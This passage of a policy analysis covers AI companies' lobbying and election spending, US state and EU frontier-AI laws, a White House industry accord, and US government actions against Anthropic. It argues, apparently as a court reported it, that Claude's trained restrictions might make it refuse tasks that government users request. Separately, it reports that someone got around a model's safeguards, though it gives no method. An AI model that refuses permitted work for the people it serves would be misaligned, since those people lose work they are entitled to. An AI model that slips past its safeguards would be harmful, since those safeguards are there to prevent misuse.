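Public opinion may matter little when voters aren't paying attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued this in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares how several European countries and Japan regulated hostile takeovers. Few voters cared about takeover rules, and organised managers usually got the ones they wanted. Politicians deferred to managers' expertise, reporters had little reason to investigate, and informal working groups, where managers were well represented, did much of the rule-making.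 Culpepper called this quiet politics. Executive pay was different because voters were angry about it and politicians could gain from opposing business.

His theory is about attention, so majority support for regulation isn't enough to make an issue noisy, because people can favour stricter AI laws in a survey and never think about them again. Better evidence of attention is that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, according to Navigator Research, although inflation and the economy still come first. Data centres also featured in major races before the midterm elections. Members of the public now write to agencies about AI in large numbers. Tran and colleagues left out 10,452 comments as too short to contain much evidence, and individuals had sent about four-fifths of them.

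AI as a whole is therefore no longer a matter of quiet politics, but many of the rules that matter most for frontier developers probably still are. Voters can see a data centre and imagine losing a job, but few will notice a change in how a law defines a frontier model, how long testers get before a release, or which incidents a company must report. These details can decide whether a law has any effect, and they lend themselves to the technical arguments that the congressional staffer found hard to win. A company that loses the public debate over whether to have rules can still succeed in shaping how they are written and enforced.

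Voters who pay attention to AI also need a way to act on their views. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party was better on the issue. Voters who see no difference between the parties can't easily punish one of them for siding with the industry.

### The missing comparison

The interviews, documents and polls all suggest that industry is pushing more for weak rules than for high barriers to competition, the two possibilities compared earlier. Experts worry more about weak rules, companies' own statements often favour voluntary standards, and most Americans want more regulation than they have.

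A gap between what the public wants and what the law requires can have many causes. Congress fails to pass popular bills on many subjects, and a president may oppose regulation because he sincerely worries about China. To show how much the industry contributed to the gap, a researcher would have to know what rule lawmakers would have made without its pressure, and none of these methods can establish that. For example, Yew and Judge recount that Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act and that the final law exempted much of it. Many independent programmers and academics also wanted the exemption, so the EU might have granted it without Google's request.

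Researchers could get closer to measuring companies' influence on policy by comparing drafts of a bill before and after officials met with companies, or by comparing similar states where developers lobbied to very different degrees. The first approach requires meeting records, which governments often don't publish. The second requires many states to consider similar bills at about the same time, as US states have recently begun to do.

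## Election spending and AI lawmaking, 2024 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on frontier AI, Congress twice declined to block such laws, and the European Union began to enforce its own. In most of these cases the companies' requests are on record, so anyone can compare them with what became law.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. It was each company's highest quarter yet, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Those filings add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. The filings aren't fully comparable, because Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two use the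 lobbying statute's. By the watchdog's count, the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

These sums are small for the AI developers, which could spend many times more on lobbying with little effect on their finances. Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 it earned that quarter. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, 2026).

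Election spending is much larger, and AI money is on both sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, wants a single set of light federal rules to override stricter state ones. It had raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks its filings. About $75 million of that came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

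Its rival, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. By September 2026 it had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million and that employees of Google and OpenAI also contributed. Some OpenAI employees were therefore funding the side opposed to the one their company's president funded.

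| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's filings show only $37.3 million spent directly for or against candidates. The rest presumably went to expenses such as staff and issue advertising.

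Both networks also include nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, so voters can't tell from the filings whose money paid for many of the advertisements. One of these nonprofits passed nearly $10 million to Public First's Democratic arm in the spring of 2026. That nonprofit could not legally spend Anthropic's first $20 million gift on elections, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

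### The New York primary

The networks' most expensive fight was the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 in New York's 12th congressional district, in the middle of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI bill. He entered the race in October 2025, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

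That December, while the governor was still deciding whether to sign Bores's bill, Leading the Future began running advertisements against him that said the bill would "crush jobs". The network eventually spent about $8 million against him, and its filings show no spending against any other candidate. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that groups favouring AI safety rules spent $19 million in support of Bores. Public First supplied $15 million of that.

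Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, whom neither side had backed, won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, a distant third. Lasher had been the favourite and had received $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, but Lasher supported AI regulation too.

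It isn't clear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for safety laws, said Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin credits a backlash against the advertisements, but the $19 million spent in favour of Bores could explain his rise just as well.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator in another state may notice only that Bores wrote an AI law, faced $8 million of attacks and lost. That could discourage new bills even if the advertisements changed no votes. But the campaign also cost the network donations. After protests by OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, the super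 PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's record in November, 41 wins out of 48, looks impressive until one asks how many of those candidates would have won anyway. The number that matters is

Extra wins = actual wins − the sum of each candidate's chance of winning without the money

Suppose 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without help and the other eight each had a 40% chance. They would be expected to win about 41 races in total. Suppose also that each of Public First's 17 candidates had a 50% chance without help. Its 10 wins would then be 1.5 more than expected, which would suggest more influence despite a much worse record. That evidence would still be weak, because 17 coin tosses produce 10 or more heads about 31% of the time.

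These chances are invented, but Leading the Future did favour likely winners. In one round of spending, it backed the front-runners for the Republican Senate nominations in Louisiana and Oklahoma, according to *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (Fox News, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both networks largely withdrew from direct support in most general elections. Shortly before the vote, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

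The main exception was South Carolina. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $5.2 million, depending on the source, to help the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. The network stepped in because she was already in trouble, and Democrats did well across the country, so her loss doesn't prove the money was useless.

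Winning candidates don't always do what their backers hope, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First also advertised for him because he seemed to oppose federal pre-emption. Both networks could count his election as a win, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First also helped elect Scott Wiener, who had written California's two frontier AI bills as a state senator.

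### California's two bills

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors. The original version would also have created a state agency for frontier models. In August 2024 Wiener removed the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, partly in response to Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, saying it was too broad and could stifle innovation.

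Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their 2025 report favoured disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener turned these ideas into SB 53. The law makes large developers publish a safety plan and follow it, but it doesn't require them to take reasonable care, be able to shut a model down or undergo audits, which an earlier draft had included. SB 53 passed after significant changes at the request of AI developers, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote.

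Whether the companies won or lost depends on what SB 53 is compared with. It is much weaker than the bill the legislature passed a year earlier, but California had no frontier AI law before it. The governor who vetoed the stronger bill was elected and had his own reasons to protect the state's largest industry, so the veto alone doesn't show capture.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December Governor Kathy Hochul replaced its text with wording almost identical to California's SB 53. AI companies had been asking for a bill closer to California's. Legislators negotiated some of their provisions back in, and Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions.

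| Provision | Passed by the legislature in 2025 | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | Developers may not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Removed |
| Independent audit | Every year | Removed |
| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developers covered | Those spending more than $100 million on computing | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
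| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection | Removed |
| Regulator | State homeland security division | New financial services office that can write rules |

The switch from computing costs to revenue exempts start-ups that have raised billions but sell little, as well as many Chinese developers. But the law also creates a dedicated New York office, funded by fees on developers, and sets a much shorter reporting deadline than California's usual 15 days.

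Of the three state laws, the RAISE Act comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. With the legislature's bill as a measure of the public interest, the final law moved away from that interest, as companies had asked. But there is no proof that the companies caused the change. Hochul may have wanted matching rules in the two states for her own reasons, and she rewrote the bill in the same week that President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. If this was capture, it was weak capture, because the public probably still benefits from the law.

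In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic at first supported different bills. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected a developer from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if it had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic backed SB 3261, which required public safety plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children (Fortune, 2026).

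Both companies then supported SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, a requirement that companies had avoided in the first two states. TechNet, a trade group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without any national standards. The bill still passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

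The audit requirement is weaker than it sounds. It doesn't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors will check only whether a developer follows its own safety plan, so a company with a poor plan could pass. The largest fine is $3 million, which Anthropic earns in about 23 minutes at its recent rate.

### Attempts to block state laws

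In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Supporters of the provision tried to add a similar one to the annual defence bill at the end of the year, but failed.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, with more than $100 million in commitments. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which predicts that a group that loses a formal contest will invest more in informal power. Kovacevich instead thinks the network's founders were reacting to Anthropic's support for state laws.

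In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration disliked. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The administration also urged Congress to pass a law pre-empting state AI laws and published the *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (AGORA, 2026), which remains a proposal. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. He publicly resisted and later won his primary for the state Senate.

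The order did not stop New York from completing its law or Illinois from passing one. It may have discouraged legislators elsewhere from introducing bills, but nobody can measure that effect. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states with frontier AI laws account for about 40% of the American AI market. A developer that sells nationwide already has to comply with those laws, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard.

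Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate. That threshold usually favours companies, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. But it also makes it hard for developers to get state AI laws pre-empted, since that requires a federal law.

### The European rules

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as the French company Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister.

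The final law kept the duties but scaled them to risk. Every provider must document its models and publish a summary of its training data, with exceptions for some open-source models. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. It was due in May 2025 but came out in July, three weeks before the duties took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. More than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause on the main parts of the Act. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, though it could not fine providers until a year after the rules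 took effect.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. The delay would mainly help companies that build or use AI products in those areas. Frontier developers got a softer law than the Parliament had wanted, but they failed to stop binding duties or their enforcement.

### The White House Accord

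The White House Accord began as an industry proposal. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg discussed AI regulation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner in September 2026. He then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped recruit other companies, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed within about a week of the dinner. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

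The Accord has four layers of checks. It gave no dates for them, but in early December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
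| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Oversee the team and the auditor | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company chooses its own auditor and that the text sets no common testing method. A company could therefore hire a friendly auditor for a narrow review and still keep its promise. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could expose them to antitrust claims.

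There are two indirect ways to enforce the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise might count as deception. However, the commission's chairman is also a vice-chairman of the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so enforcement may depend on what the administration wants. State law offers a stronger route. If a developer includes the Accord's checks in the safety plan California requires, the state can fine it for failing to follow them.

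Zuckerberg's role shows that the industry acted to shape federal policy, but not what the government would have done otherwise. Congress had passed no binding law for the Accord to replace, but the Accord does give opponents of a federal law an argument for waiting. It says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

### Who won

| Contest | What companies wanted | Result |
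|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Most large developers opposed it; Anthropic cautiously supported the amended bill | Win for the opponents |
| SB 53 | Developers sought a weaker bill; Anthropic endorsed the later version | Compromise |
| RAISE Act | AI companies wanted it to match SB 53 | Compromise, mostly on their terms |
| SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it; TechNet opposed mandatory audits | Loss for TechNet |
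| Ban on state AI laws | Leading the Future's backers wanted federal rules to override state ones | Loss so far |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Many companies wanted voluntary codes or a pause | Compromise, with binding duties |
| White House Accord | Six companies promised to police themselves | Win |

Stigler's original theory, in which an industry obtains the regulation it wants, doesn't fit this record well, because the companies disagree about what they want and have lost some important votes. Peltzman's version fits better, because officials kept settling on rules that gave something to both sides. SB 1047 is an exception, although California passed a compromise the following year.

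The record also supports the prediction of weak rules more than the prediction of high barriers. Companies mostly asked legislators to remove audits, release restrictions and large fines, and New York and Illinois followed California in exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties. Critics say Anthropic supports regulation to hold back its competitors. That may be true of its largest competitors, since Anthropic had already published a safety plan and could comply easily, but these laws do little to keep out small newcomers.

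The industry did best when a few people settled the text in private, as in the governor's rewrite of the RAISE Act and the drafting of the Accord, and worst in recorded votes on simple questions, such as whether to ban state AI laws for a decade. Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict this pattern, although seven contests are too few to test it properly. The next quiet decisions will be the detailed rules from New York's new office and the standard for an adequate audit in Illinois.

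## How the US government has used its power over AI companies

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, predicted that the US government would gain control of frontier AI through many small measures and seize a company only as a last resort. It gave three reasons: some of the leading developers belonged to companies worth more than $1 trillion, a takeover would remove the competition that had put America ahead, and officials could meet nearly all their security needs without one.

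Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a different forecast a few months earlier in *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become far more capable than people within a few years, and thought no government would leave it to start-ups. He wrote that the United States would have some form of government-led project, comparable to the Manhattan Project, by 2027 or 2028.

The forecasts overlap more than their labels suggest, since Aschenbrenner allowed that his project might work through contracts, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing. They differ mainly on whether frontier development ends up in one place under one chain of command. Cheng and Katzke's forecast is harder to prove wrong, because their levers range from reporting duties to government-appointed executives, so almost any federal action short of seizure fits. A fairer test is whether officials used the levers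 step by step as national security worries grew, as the two researchers described.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and the relationship went well at first. Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military were looser than the commercial ones, allowing offensive hacking, for example, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

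That autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, required every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit any lawful use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. Or it might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats contradict each other, since Claude can't be both too risky for the government to use and too important for it to do without.

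Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Both men made their announcements on social media, days before the Pentagon produced its only written justification, a four-page memorandum.

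Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes. Officials had traditionally used the supply-chain label against companies linked to foreign adversaries, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here".

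More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute.

### Two courts, two statutes

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after the president's post. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and it couldn't. Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years while officials praised its work and raised no security concern.

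The 2010 statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The statute also gave Hegseth no power over other agencies or over contractors' unrelated business. The evidence of danger was thin, because Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin rejected a separate claim about the president's constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

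The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Theory predicts that law restrains a government least in an emergency, and the D.C. Circuit held back for that reason, but another court did not.

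On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to work during an operation. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views, and that prompt notice with a chance to object afterwards was sufficient.

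Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds in safety limits. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

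The two rulings are mostly compatible because the statutes differ. The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). However, the courts disagree about motive, and Lin's account fits the facts better. The Pentagon kept negotiating with a company it had just called a threat, and by April the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model. But Katsas had a good point about training. Although Anthropic can't access a model after delivery, it can train it beforehand to refuse certain requests, and the Pentagon's tests might miss this.

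Anthropic therefore remains shut out of Pentagon work, including work done by contractors, but other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for their non-Pentagon work. In March, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation "political theater" and predicted that it would not stick, which was partly right.

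On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. The administration opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

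Anthropic has survived the exclusion and kept both restrictions. It listed on the stock market eight weeks after losing the appeal. A weapons maker that lost the Pentagon as a customer would probably have had to give in, and a younger AI developer with few other customers might have had to as well.

### Who should decide on lawful military use

The government argues that the president is elected and a software supplier is not. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product that a mission depends on, because commanders then can't be sure the product will work.

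Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, and that a supplier knows its product's faults better than a customer does. It also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In their supporting brief, the former officials argue that developers will have a reason not to build safeguards if one that the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a supply-chain designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

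If Congress had recently decided how the military may use AI on Americans' data, a company that imposed stricter terms would be substituting its judgement for that of elected lawmakers. But where the statutes are older than the technology, a use can be lawful simply because nobody thought to prohibit it. In that case, elected lawmakers have not decided whether to allow it, and the decision falls to either the company's executives or the officials who want the capability.

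The dispute is harder to interpret because OpenAI's contracts contain limits that sound like the ones the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic. They rule out mass domestic surveillance and using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Perhaps officials objected to Anthropic more than to its limits. Or OpenAI's limits may leave more of the decision to the Pentagon, as Amodei implied when he told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. A statute would settle the matter better than either company's contract, because it would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

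### Early access to new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to create secret tests of models' hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme had to protect developers' trade secrets and limit what the government could do with the models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

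The order rests on the president's authority over federal agencies, so it can direct officials to make offers to companies but cannot require companies to accept them. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars using the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the president had postponed an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to take place. EY says that White House officials and companies had worried about the earlier draft's effect on innovation. That is evidence of industry influence, though officials who shared the worry might have changed the text anyway.

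The government already had some early access under voluntary agreements with several leading developers, which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced on 5 May. The June order added the secret tests and gave the security agencies a larger role, with the NSA running the testing.

A voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now think the government expects early access and regular consultation before major launches. Developers need so much else from the government that a company may cooperate without any official threatening it. Voters and courts would struggle to tell whether such a company had cooperated voluntarily.

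The White House Accord of September moved some of the checking back to the companies, but the order's early-access scheme doesn't depend on the Accord. A later president could withdraw the order or try to make access compulsory. Compulsory access would need authority from Congress, although a president might look for it in an old statute.

### The Fable 5 restriction

Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control directive to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that the company had released to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented.

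Export controls can apply inside the country because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if the person is in California. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied.

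The government acted because it believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it gave no public evidence or details. Amazon's cloud business, which runs Anthropic's models for customers, had reportedly alerted officials. A cloud company may well be the first to notice misuse. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, so officials need a way to check such warnings independently.

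Testing before release did not protect Anthropic from a recall. Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive* reports that, according to the company, the US government, Britain's AI safety institute and outside organisations had all tested Fable 5 before launch, and none had found a general way to defeat its safeguards. If a later discovery can lead to an immediate recall, early access informs the government but gives the developer no assurance that its model can stay on the market. New evidence can justify a recall, and drug regulators do withdraw approved medicines, but they normally have published grounds for doing so, and the manufacturer can contest the decision.

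Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said new releases would essentially stop if officials applied that standard to every developer. The company did not dispute that government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in statute, with clear criteria and technical evidence.

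The restriction was temporary, and its practical limits were probably stronger than its legal ones. Americans lost access too, which made a long ban difficult for the administration. The main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for challenging agencies in court. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but it couldn't easily argue, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, that the decision was arbitrary or lacked evidence. Export control is therefore more dangerous than the supply-chain label, although the label has received far more attention.

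### A request and an investigation

Officials have also asked OpenAI to limit a release. They needed no legal basis to ask, and OpenAI could lawfully have refused. But a request leaves no order for a judge to review, and Anthropic's experience gives every developer a reason to agree. If a request came with a threat, a developer could try to rely on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not suppress speech by threatening a speaker's business relationships. The developer would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is a form of speech.

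The Federal Trade Commission has used more ordinary powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an investigation that began that summer. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

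The commission is relying on its long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its demands are binding, but a company can ask for narrower ones, and the commission has to go to court if a company refuses to comply. The commission was still gathering evidence in late October. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

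This power works better against broken promises than against dangerous capabilities, because a developer that truthfully described a dangerous model might not have deceived anyone. The commission could then try to show that the release was unfair, which requires substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the benefits.

### General rules or pressure on one company

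Regulation applies to every company that does the same thing. The federal actions of 2026 vary a good deal in how well they meet that standard. The levels below refer to the ladder of state involvement, which runs from reporting duties at level 1 to government operation at level 6.

| Action | Legal basis | Binding? | Level | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" in Pentagon contracts | Defence secretary's memorandum | Only for companies that want a contract | 3, conditions on use | All suppliers of AI services |
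| Ban across government and among defence contractors | Presidential and Pentagon directives, and the 2010 procurement law | Yes, until Lin suspended it | 3, used as a penalty | Anthropic |
| Exclusion from Pentagon work | 2018 supply-chain law | Yes | 3, used as a penalty | Anthropic |
| Early access to models | Executive order | No | 2, testing | Any developer of a covered model |
| Fable 5 restriction | Export controls | Yes | 3 in its wording, 4 in effect | Anthropic |
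| Request to limit a release | None | No | 4, a say over release | OpenAI |
| Consumer protection investigation | Federal Trade Commission's existing powers | Yes, with courts available | 1, reporting | Several developers |

Carrying out the Defense Production Act threat would have gone further than anything in the table. Officials would have decided what Anthropic supplied and on what terms, which is close to running that part of the business.

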